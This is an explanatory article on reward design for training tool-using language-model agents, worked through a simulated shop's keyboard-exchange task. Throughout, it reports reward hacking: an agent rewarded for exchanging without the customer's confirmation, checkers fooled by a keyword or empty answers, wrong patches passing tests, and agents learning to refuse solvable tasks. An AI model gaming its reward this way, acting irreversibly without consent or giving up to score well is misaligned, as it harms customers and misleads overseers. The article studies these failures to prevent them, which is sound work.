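# Reward Design for Agentic Reinforcement Learning: Outcome, Progress, Format, Efficiency and Safety Rewards Compared

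## How a reward trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to do more of whatever scored well. Developers began to use the method on large language models at scale in 2022, mostly to make single answers fit human preferences. From 2024 on, they extended it to agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a shop's order system, and reading the results before taking the next step.

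An agent can reach the same result by many routes, and nobody can write down the right move for every situation it may meet. It is much easier to write a check on the result, so the reward has to convey most of what the developers want to teach. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as the ceiling on what such training can achieve.

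### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The environment responds to each of the policy's outputs, which are often tool calls. It consists of the tools, the databases behind them and sometimes a user. An output and the response to it make one turn, and a complete attempt at a task, from the first turn to the last, is a rollout.

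In each training cycle, the policy attempts the same task several times. The attempts, called rollouts, differ because a language model generates text partly at random. A reward function scores each rollout, and the algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the outputs in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The updated policy produces the next batch of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the two most common algorithms for this training, used 64 attempts per question.

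No step of the cycle shows the policy a correct rollout, so training mostly strengthens behaviour the policy already produces occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reports a result consistent with this. After training, a majority vote over the model's answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right did not rise. The result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and other training runs may add new behaviour. For a designer, this means that a reward for asking customers for confirmation has no effect if the agent never asks.

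### One task, four rollouts

Customer service is a useful example because a program can check the result, but how the agent reaches it also matters. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which change the database, and a document of shop rules. One rule requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents that talk with users while they work, uses the same benchmark and lists the confirmation requirement among its constraints.

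In a simplified version of one of these tasks, a customer has received a keyboard and wants to exchange it for one with clicky switches. Suppose the policy makes four attempts.

| Rollout | Result | Customer's confirmation | Tool calls | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct exchange | Agent asked first and got a yes | 12 | All calls valid |
| B | Correct exchange | Agent never asked | 6 | All calls valid |
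| C | No exchange, database unchanged | Nothing to confirm | 6 | All calls valid |
| D | No exchange, database unchanged | Nothing to confirm | 12 | One malformed call |

In A, the agent names the replacement and the price difference, waits for the customer to agree, and then makes the exchange. In B, it picks the same replacement but makes the exchange immediately. In C and D, it wrongly tells the customer that the shop stocks no such keyboard. D makes twice as many tool calls as C, and the tool rejects one of them because it is missing a bracket.

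Yao and colleagues score a rollout by multiplying the results of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first checks whether the final database exactly matches the one correct end state, and the second checks whether the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Rollouts A and B earn 1, while C and D earn 0.

The algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, converts such scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout did than expected, and GRPO takes the average of the group as the expectation:

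$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. The mean and standard deviation of the four rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 are both 0.5. A and B therefore get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and C and D get −1.

GRPO then assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in it. The update raises a token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction in that direction, there is no further incentive to move it, which limits how much each update changes the policy. An extra penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

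Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only A had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.7, and the other three would have had about −0.6 each. Some versions, including the one in Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, omit this division. With two successes out of four, the advantages are then +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. In either version, a group whose rollouts all score the same gives no training signal.

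Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two common algorithms. It trains a value function, usually a second model about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward will follow from each point of a rollout. PPO computes advantages against that estimate, so different tokens can get different advantages. The second model takes up memory and computing time, and it is hard to train well when only the last token carries a reward. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value function now dominate, although some researchers argue that learned values would help on long tasks.

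With the outcome reward alone, the agent in B gets the same +1 for changing a customer's order without asking as the agent in A gets for asking permission, and the update makes both actions more likely. Nothing else in the set-up prevents the unconfirmed change. The exchange tool's code checks the order's status, the stock and the payment method, but the need for confirmation appears only in the tool's description and the shop rules. Yao and colleagues note that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient, and give the example of an agent that issues a return without confirmation.

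The original form of GRPO even favors B slightly, because it averages over the tokens of each rollout. If B is half as long as A, each token in B gets twice the weight of a token in A.

### Five kinds of reward

A designer who wants to favour A over B can make the outcome check more precise or reward other things too. The second approach has become common. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training environments for agents, describes a shift from rewarding only the outcome to combining several reward terms. Most of these terms belong to one of five kinds.

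| Reward | What it measures | When the agent gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the final result is right, such as an order record that matches the target | Once, at the end of the rollout | Teaching the task itself |
| Progress | Whether the agent has come closer to the result, such as finding the right replacement | During the rollout, after a turn or at a milestone | Giving a signal where full success is rare |
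| Format | Whether the output follows the required syntax, such as a valid tool call | At each call, or once for the whole rollout | Keeping calls executable |
| Efficiency | The tokens, turns, tool calls or time spent | At each turn or at the end | Cutting waste and endless loops |
| Safety | Whether the agent kept to the limits on its actions, such as asking before an exchange, even if the task fails | At the action concerned or at the end | Preventing harm that the outcome check misses |

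Actual systems combine these rewards in different ways. *Agent World Model* (2026) checks the syntax of every tool call and ends the rollout at the first violation, with a reward of −1. Only rollouts that end normally go to a judge, a language model that scores the result with the help of code. Under this scheme, D would have stopped at its malformed call. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains search agents, is similarly strict about format, on the grounds that even a small violation makes the call fail and spoils the whole rollout. It adds an efficiency reward that is constant over a range of acceptable lengths and falls with the square of the excess length once the agent starts to loop.

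The training reward in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) centres on safety. A judge compares whole rollouts of the same task and awards between 0 and 3 points for safety, preferring, for example, an early refusal to a late abort. Correct format adds up to 2 points. A turn of L tokens, where L is over 400, reduces the reward by (L − 400)/400 points, so a 600-token turn reduces it by half a point.

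Papers don't use the names of the five kinds consistently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, adds a weighted "process reward" and a weighted reward for speed to the reward for task performance. The process reward includes penalties for malformed tool calls and rewards for well-structured reasoning. *SearchArt* puts both format and efficiency under "process reward". A reader who compares two such systems has to check what each term measures.

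Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A sparse reward comes only at the end of a rollout, or only on full success, like the 0 or 1 for the keyboard exchange. A dense reward comes more often or in finer grades, like the process reward in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, which gives a value for every step. Dense rewards can speed up learning a lot. But someone has to specify them, and Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives the policy another way to exploit the reward.

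### Why agents are harder to reward than single answers

When a model answers a single question, everything relevant is in the prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes training on such answers as a one-step decision problem, whereas an agent takes many steps in a world it observes only in part.

The most obvious problem is the number of steps. By Zhang's figures, an answer to a problem from the mathematics benchmark MATH takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens in a single turn. A task from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and may produce only one bit of feedback at the end. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which turns deserve credit or blame for the result. GRPO in its basic form does not distinguish between turns. In rollout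 D, the eleven well-formed calls get the same −1 as the malformed one, and in rollout B, the agent's greeting gets the same +1 as the unauthorised exchange.

This crude treatment can still work, because a harmless step appears in good and bad rollouts alike, so its advantages roughly cancel over many groups. Longer rollouts probably need more groups, though it is unclear how many more. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is about a hundred times weaker in a rollout of 100 turns than in a single answer, but warns elsewhere that no universal multiplier exists. The warning is safer to rely on, because the noise also depends on the task and on how the actions relate to each other.

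Hidden state makes it harder to tell which step caused a failure. Neither the agent nor the customer in the simulated shop can see the database, and the agent knows only what its calls return. A step that looks foolish afterwards may have been the best one available at the time. In other environments, a tool may time out. Users also add randomness. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the strongest model in their 2024 comparison, it solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. They had set the agent's randomness to the minimum and left the simulated customer's high, so much of that variation probably came from the customer. Part of the difference between a rollout with a reward of +1 and one with −1 can therefore be luck.

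An agent's actions also have consequences. Zhang and colleagues distinguish text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions that fetch information or change something. A customer can ignore a clumsy sentence, but a second exchange can't correct a wrong one, because the simulated shop allows only one exchange per delivered order. In one recorded rollout, the customer wanted to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat. GPT-4o exchanged one item first and could then not exchange the other. Rollouts C and D earned 0 but left the order unchanged. A fifth rollout that exchanged the keyboard for the wrong model would also have earned 0, although the result would be clearly worse for the customer.

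### Reward hacking and evaluation

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which an agent was rewarded for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly instead of racing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It treats the training reward as a proxy for a true reward, and calls the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Across all policies that choose their actions by probabilities, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. The result shows what is possible in principle, but an agent may never find the exploit in a given training run.

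*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says the problem arises because a reward compresses many features of behaviour into one number, so different behaviours end up with the same score, as rollouts A and B do. One B among many A's does little damage, but training can make B more common. In an invented example, the agent completes 60% of exchanges correctly before training and asks first in 90% of those, so the shop would accept 54% of all exchanges. After training, it completes 80% correctly but asks first in only half of those, perhaps because a question gives the customer a chance to change the request. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, while the share the shop would accept has fallen to 40%.

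To notice this, the designer needs an evaluation that is separate from the training reward and measures what the shop wants, including what the reward leaves out. The evaluation can be slower and more expensive than the reward because it only has to cover a sample of rollouts. People can read the transcripts, or a language model can check them against particular rules, which Yao and colleagues suggest adding to their benchmark. Repeating the database comparison would show the rise to 80% but not the fall.

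## Writing the outcome reward

The outcome reward trains the agent to do the task itself, so it has to work before any other reward can help. Its designer decides what to check, whether to give partial credit, and whether a program or a judge does the checking.

### What to check

When a task changes records, a program can compare the final database with a correct copy, as τ-bench does for the keyboard exchange. The agent may make its lookups in any order, and the comparison catches every unwanted change, such as a second order cancelled by mistake. It misses anything the database doesn't record, including whether the customer agreed. It also allows only one correct end state. If two keyboards in the catalogue fit the request and the correct copy lists one of them, an agent that picks the other earns 0.

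A designer can compare tool calls instead of records. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on 20 simulated services, including a shop. For each call in a reference solution, a program checks whether the agent called the same tool with the same argument names, after the calls it depends on. An agent that makes half of the required calls gets partial credit, but one that finds the keyboard by a route missing from the reference solution loses points even if the exchange is correct.

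Software tasks usually come with tests, which the designer hides from the agent. In one task from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming problems, a function in the library moto lists security rules but ignores the filter that the caller passes in. If the hidden tests cover two kinds of filter, a patch that handles only those two kinds would pass, and so would a patch that fixes the function but makes it ten times slower.

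Gaps like the first are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench tasks. Having a language model write more tests can cause the opposite problem. In the same study, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

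For a question with a short answer, a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored one. This check rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. An exact match also gives full reward to a lucky guess.

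Research reports and other open-ended work have no single correct answer to compare against, so designers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores one by one. A rubric does not cover criteria that its author did not think of.

### All-or-nothing or graded scores

An all-or-nothing reward gives credit only for complete success, while a graded reward also gives credit for partial success, for example based on the share of hidden tests that pass. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) compared the two on SWE-Gym in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 90 tasks, with 4 attempts per task and 15 passes through the tasks, and evaluated it on 25 others. In two further runs, language models wrote the tests for the reward.

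| Reward in training | Score on the 25 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 4% |
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The model learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, probably because so few attempts succeeded. If the model solved every task 4% of the time, all four attempts would fail in 0.96⁴, or 85%, of groups, and those groups give no training signal. The share of tests passed can still differ between four failed patches. Larger groups would probably have helped the all-or-nothing reward too, because with 24 attempts per task, every attempt would fail in only 38% of groups.

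The experiment is small. Each evaluation task counts for 4 percentage points, so 22% is five or six tasks and the base model's 4% is one. The choice of tasks alone gives the 22% a standard error of up to 8 points, not counting variation between training runs. Wang and Ammanabrolu also score SWE-Gym by the share of tests passed, the same measure the graded reward uses, so it is unclear how many tasks the model solved completely. The gap between 4.2% and 22% is still large enough to suggest that partial credit helps when tasks are hard and groups are small, but the gap between 7.2% and 9.3% is half a task and could easily be chance.

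Factors other than the reward also mattered. In a separate comparison with the same model, GRPO left the score at 3% when the agent could make only 10 tool calls, but raised it to 22% with 40 calls and a longer context.

A graded score should not count tests that already pass on the untouched code, because otherwise an agent that changes nothing earns points. Partial credit makes sense only where a partial result is better than none. Suppose a graded check for the exchange gives a third of a point each for the order's status, the payment method and the replacement item. An irreversible exchange for the wrong model would then earn 2/3, while rollouts C and D, which leave the order alone, would earn 0. All-or-nothing scoring is safer for this task, perhaps with a negative score for a wrong change.

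### Program or judge

Wang and Ammanabrolu call CodeRM-8B and GPT-4.1 judges, but the two models wrote test suites rather than scoring the patches by their own judgment. The comparison is therefore between tests from different sources, and the tests that came with the tasks did better by about three evaluation tasks.

Gupta and Joshi compare rule-based checkers and language model judges more directly on the math benchmark MATH-500. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while the language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Some judges also approve answers without content. When researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer, GPT-4o approved it 14.6% of the time on average and Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time. Both models are old, and newer judges may be harder to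 fool. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 50 papers to recommend running code wherever possible and using learned judgements of quality only to refine code that already works. Some of the systems it covers instead score code by its similarity to a reference solution, either because the code is a fragment or because running a whole repository's tests takes too much compute. In the shop, similarly, a program should compare the records, and a judge should decide only what the records can't show, such as whether the agent described the replacement accurately.

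### How verifier errors change the training

A verifier or judge can accept a wrong result (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Under GRPO, either mistake changes the advantages of the whole group.

Of the four attempts at the keyboard exchange, the outcome check counts A and B as correct. A judge that reads only the conversation may accept the agent's statement in C that the shop stocks no such keyboard, and may reject D only because of the malformed call. A program that compares the records exactly would reject A if the agent had saved the customer's yes in a notes field, because the extra note would make the record differ from the target.

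| Rollout | Advantage with no errors | Judge wrongly accepts C | Program wrongly rejects A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, confirmed) | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| B (correct, unconfirmed) | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| C (no exchange) | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| D (no exchange, malformed call) | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

When the judge accepts C, the update makes the agent more likely to state something false about the stock. When the program rejects A, the update makes the agent less likely to ask for confirmation and reinforces the unconfirmed exchange in B more strongly than before.

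Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a formula for the average effect of random errors. Let $\delta_{FP}$ be the share of wrong results that the verifier accepts and $\delta_{FN}$ the share of right results that it rejects. The expected difference between the advantage of a right rollout and that of a wrong one is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}}{\sigma}$$

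where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With no errors, the gap in the example is 1/0.5 = 2. With either error, the verifier misjudges one of the two right rollouts or one of the two wrong ones, so the numerator is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.43, and the gap shrinks to about 1.15. If both errors hit the same group, the numerator is 0 and the right rollouts do no better than the wrong ones. A verifier with a negative numerator trains the agent to fail.

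The two errors reduce the gap equally here only because half of the rollouts are correct. On a hard task where 5% are correct, the gap without errors is 4.6. If the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong results, about two thirds of accepted rollouts are wrong and the gap falls to 2.6. If it instead rejects 10% of the right results, the gap falls only to 4.3. False positives are therefore the greater concern on hard tasks, while false negatives are on easy ones.

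In this theory, random errors merely slow learning as long as the numerator stays positive. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion, and some results in Gupta and Joshi's survey support it. One model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed with 30% reversed. Slower learning also means a worse model when the training budget is fixed. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code with a numerator of 0.3, it scored between 14.6 and 16.0, depending on which error was more frequent, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

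A designer who knows the verifier's error rates can try to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests two corrections in training with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. One replaces each reward $r$ with $(r - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1 - 0.2)$, so that an accepted rollout gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, a right result then gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. Anyone using this one should check that the rest of the algorithm doesn't undo it, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any linear rescaling of a group's rewards.

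Systematic checker errors are more dangerous than random ones because the agent can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model ended at 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%.

### Building the check from a hidden answer

Someone who writes a verifier from the task description and the agent's files has to solve the task first, and may make the same mistakes as the agent. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from the answer. Its program generates a complete, correct dataset, writes it to files, then damages the files and records the damage. The agent receives the damaged files, and the verifier compares the agent's output with the undamaged original.

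In one of their tasks, the agent reconstructs the accounts of a fictitious company. The files give the company's cash for 2025 as 230, 239, 243 or 246 million dollars, depending on the document, and a policy document explains which source takes precedence. The right figure is 246. Someone writing the verifier from the files alone could easily settle on 243, which comes from an official amendment, and the verifier would then reject every correct solution.

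Hu and colleagues also test each task before they use it. A reference solution must earn the full score, and a second solver, written independently, must produce identical output. If the outputs differ, the task description is ambiguous and the task is discarded. Fourteen attempts at cheating, such as empty output or a copy of the input, must score 0. Rewriting a correct output without changing its meaning must not change the score. The solvers share no code with the verifier, so a bug in one does not hide a bug in the other.

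Most of these tests also apply to the keyboard exchange. The untouched database must score 0, while a hand-written solution and one that looks up the same facts in a different order must both score 1. A test with a note in the record would have revealed the false negative in rollout A.

To measure the value of the hidden answer, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write verifiers from the agent's view, without that answer, and used them to train Qwen3.5-9B. In 88% of the groups, all 24 rollouts earned the same score, so training discarded those groups. On 18 separate computing and mathematics tasks, the trained model averaged 0.24 and the untrained model 0.25.

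This doesn't prove that the hidden answer makes a better agent, because training with the hidden-answer verifier and a reward only at the end also gave 0.25. The score rose to 0.29 only with an added progress reward. The difference in compute is clearer. A training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with the hidden answer and 22.3 with the verifiers written from the agent's view, presumably because training with those verifiers had to replace more discarded groups.

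### Rubrics for open-ended work

A rubric written from the question alone has the same weakness as a verifier written from the agent's view. Its author has to guess what a good report would contain. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathers the evidence first. A language model splits a topic into ever narrower questions and finds documents that answer each one. It then derives the research question and the rubric from this tree of evidence, and a second model checks that they fit together. The rubrics have an average of seven criteria, more than half of which require particular facts.

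During training, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program divides the score by 4. The rubric reward for a report $y$ is the weighted average

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $s_r(y)$ is the score on criterion $r$ and $w_r$ its weight. Suppose the criteria have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them. It earns (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0)/2 = 0.625. In an average like this, good scores elsewhere can make up for a serious error, so a designer who wants one criterion to be decisive has to treat it separately. Zhu and colleagues give the rubric half of the total reward and divide the rest between format, citations and search.

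They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions with different rubrics, for 75 steps each. With rubrics from the evidence tree, it averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks for research reports, up from 60.8 before training. With rubrics that a language model wrote from the question alone, it averaged 64.8. When that language model searched for documents before writing the rubrics, the average was 63.3. The differences are modest for single training runs, and at least two of the benchmarks also score reports against rubrics, so they may miss some of the same flaws as the reward.

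In a second test, independent of these benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The judge failed to score the original above the corrupted version in 6% of pairs with the evidence-tree rubrics, and in 13% with the rubrics written after a search. It would presumably miss a single invented date more often, since each corrupted report contained at least three errors.

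### Tasks without a solution

Suppose the shop really has no clicky keyboard. The right result is then an unchanged order and a customer who knows why, so C, which earned 0 before, is now correct. Comparing databases isn't enough to confirm this, because an agent that crashes on its first turn also leaves the order unchanged. The check must also require the agent to say clearly that the exchange is impossible and give the right reason.

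The training data must also contain such tasks, or the agent never gets a reward for refusing. Of the 13,517 examples that Abdelaziz and colleagues use, 1,122 require no tool call, for instance because no available tool fits the request. Another 1,500 lack a tool that the task needs, and the agent should ask for clarification. These examples need a separate scoring rule, because a score based on the share of required calls would divide by zero when no call is required. The trained models improved by up to 6.8 points on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, but that gain reflects the whole training set and reward, so the contribution of the refusals is unclear.

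Rewarding refusals can also teach an agent to give up. Suppose a refusal earns 1 on an impossible task and 0 on a solvable one. If the agent judges that a task is impossible with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q$ for refusing and $(1 - q)s$ for attempting the task, where $s$ is its success rate on similar solvable tasks. Refusing earns more whenever $q$ is above $s/(1 + s)$. This threshold is 38% for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but only 9% for one that succeeds 10% of the time, so on hard tasks the agent can do best by refusing even when a task is probably solvable. GRPO does little to correct this where every attempt fails, because a refusal then scores no worse than a failed attempt.

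Setting the reward for a refusal below 1 raises the threshold. The check can also require evidence, such as a catalogue search that covered all keyboards and found no match. A third measure is to pair each impossible task with a solvable one in which the customer makes the same request and the keyboard is in stock. The agent then has to look at the stock to earn both rewards.

Some tasks are accidentally impossible, such as those whose tests reject even the reference patch. On these tasks, every honest attempt earns 0, and so does a correct report of the fault. A rollout that earns 1 has probably exploited a flaw in the check, and the update reinforces that exploit. Designers can find and remove many of these tasks before training by running the reference solution through the verifier. Tasks on which no rollout succeeds are also worth reviewing by hand, since they may be broken rather than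 just hard.

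## Deciding whether the outcome reward is enough

Every added reward takes work to write and gives the agent something else to exploit, so a designer should first find out whether the outcome reward alone can train the agent. That reward can fail because nearly all rollouts of a task earn the same score, or because one score for a long rollout gives too little information about which turns mattered.

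### Counting the groups without a signal

If each of the $G$ rollouts in a group succeeds independently with probability $p$, the share of groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal, is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^G + p^G$$

The first term is the chance that all rollouts fail, and the second is the chance that all succeed.

| Pass rate $p$ | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 32$ |
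|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |

The pass rate has to be measured on the model that will be trained, with the same sampling settings and tool-call limit as in training. If pass rates differ between tasks, using their average in the formula underestimates the share of uniform groups. For example, if the agent never solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 40% of the time, its average pass rate is 20%, and the formula gives 17% for groups of eight. The true share is 51%, because every attempt fails in every group from the unsolved half. It is safer to run one full group on each of about 100 tasks and count the uniform groups, which gives the share to within about 10 percentage points.

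The count of prompts that give no signal should separate those where every rollout fails from those where every rollout succeeds. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80% of their training prompts gave no signal, and on many of these every rollout earned the full reward. Replacing those prompts with harder tasks would help, but adding a progress reward would not. Each rollout in their training was a single response in a conversation, so the 80% figure may not apply to multi-turn rollouts.

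A low share of uniform groups means only that the agent can learn something from the reward. Rollouts A and B both earn 1 for the keyboard exchange, so this test can't reveal that the reward ignores the customer's confirmation.

### One score for dozens of turns

An agent can learn slowly even when most groups contain both successes and failures, because a useful behaviour may only slightly raise the chance of success. Suppose an agent completes half of its exchanges, and searches the whole catalogue instead of the first page in half of its rollouts. If the full search raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, rollouts that use it have an average advantage of +0.1, and the others average −0.1. But each rollout gets an advantage of about +1 or −1, mostly because of other things that happened in it. It takes about 400 rollouts, or 50 groups of eight, before the difference between the two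 averages is twice its standard error. If the full search raised the chance from 5% to 95%, a handful of rollouts would be enough.

Long tasks tend to contain many decisions with small effects, so this problem can get worse as tasks get longer, even if the pass rate stays the same. When it occurs, there are typically plenty of mixed groups, but the score on separate tasks barely changes.

### Remedies that leave the reward unchanged

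The most obvious remedy is to use larger groups. At a pass rate of 5%, going from 8 to 32 rollouts per task cuts the share of groups without a signal from 66% to 19%, but it requires four times as many rollouts. With a fixed budget of 64 rollouts, eight groups of 8 contain on average 2.7 mixed groups, while two groups of 32 contain 1.6. The expected number of successes is 3.2 either way, so most of the benefit comes from running more rollouts.

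The extra rollouts also make each update slower. Liu and colleagues found that in their multi-turn training, updating the model took longer than generating the rollouts even with four rollouts per prompt, and update time grew faster than generation time as they added more. They therefore generated a full group but trained only on the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards. Where tools are slow or rollouts are very long, generation probably takes longer than the update, so training on fewer rollouts saves less time.

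Another option is to discard uniform groups and draw new ones until the batch is full. This fills every update with useful groups, but the discarded rollouts still cost money. With groups of eight, getting one mixed group takes about 24 rollouts at a pass rate of 5% and about 100 at 1%. Liu and colleagues found that this method lengthened training considerably. They preferred to skip prompts on which every rollout had succeeded in the previous pass through the data, because for most of training, every rollout would have succeeded again on more than 80% of them. Combined with training on fewer rollouts, this reached comparable performance 1.7 times faster on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times faster on multi-turn tasks. Skipping tasks on which every rollout fails is riskier, because those are often the tasks the agent most needs to learn.

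A designer can also start with easier tasks. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent types commands to move between rooms and handle objects. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. Its success rate on games with four rooms, six objects and eight steps rose from 1% to 12%. Training directly on the harder games gave 59%, so the transfer was only partial. Still, the increase would cut the share of groups of eight without a signal from 92% to 36%, which could be enough for a second stage of training to work. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend such a curriculum but did not test the second stage. Someone also has to build the easier tasks. In the shop, the customer could name the exact replacement in the early tasks and only describe it in later ones.

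If the agent rarely succeeds, it can learn from demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained web-browsing agents with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before this training, their 3-billion-parameter model solved 6.1% of the test tasks, and reinforcement learning alone made it slightly worse. They suspect the model produced too many incomplete or malformed actions to earn a reward often. Training it to imitate demonstrations first raised its success rate to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning with the same reward then raised it to 33.9%.

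The demonstrations took work to produce, since they came from scripts that another team had written by hand for each type of task. Demonstrations can also narrow what the agent tries. When they included long written reasoning, the agent scored 24.5% after imitation alone and only 30.3% after reinforcement learning. In TextWorld, an agent trained on 60 demonstrations and then 400 practice games scored 85% on the small games, close to the 88% reached with 5,000 games and no demonstrations. On the harder games, the agent with demonstrations scored 59%, compared with 12% for the agent without them. Demonstrations from a different environment made training collapse.

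Another remedy is to switch to PPO, whose learned value estimate lets the agent learn from a success even if every attempt at the same task succeeded. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared PPO with GRPO and with RLOO, which measures each rollout against the average of the others in its group. On the harder TextWorld games, a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 28% reached 72% with PPO, 47% with RLOO and 36% with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 1% reached 59% with PPO and stayed at 2% or below with the other two.

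Part of PPO's lead may come from tuning. Wang and Ammanabrolu describe a search for good settings only for PPO, and even the eight best combinations in that search ranged from 43% to 90% on the small games. A designer who chooses PPO therefore has to run this search as well as fit the second model in memory.

### Sparse and dense rewards compared

TextWorld can also give points for intermediate steps, which let Wang and Ammanabrolu vary how often a model received a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 games and tested it on 100 others. Before training, it won 29% of the test games.

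| Reward | Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, for completing the game only | 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| Dense | 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| Denser | 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With RLOO, both dense rewards beat the sparse one by 20 points. With PPO, the densest reward was best, but the intermediate one left the model no better than before training. Each result has a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of test games alone, and the table doesn't show the variation between training runs, so the dip to 29% could be partly luck. Dense rewards probably helped by speeding up learning within a limited number of games. At a pass rate of 29%, only about 6% of groups of eight would lack a signal if all games were equally hard.

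A dense reward did worse than a sparse one in a study much closer to the keyboard exchange. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks in τ-bench and tested it four times on each of 50 tasks from the successor benchmark. The model scored 58% before training, 68% after training with the sparse reward and 54% after training with the dense one. The dense reward gave 1 point for a call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for any lookup and 0.1 for any other database change, and subtracted points for errors and repeated calls.

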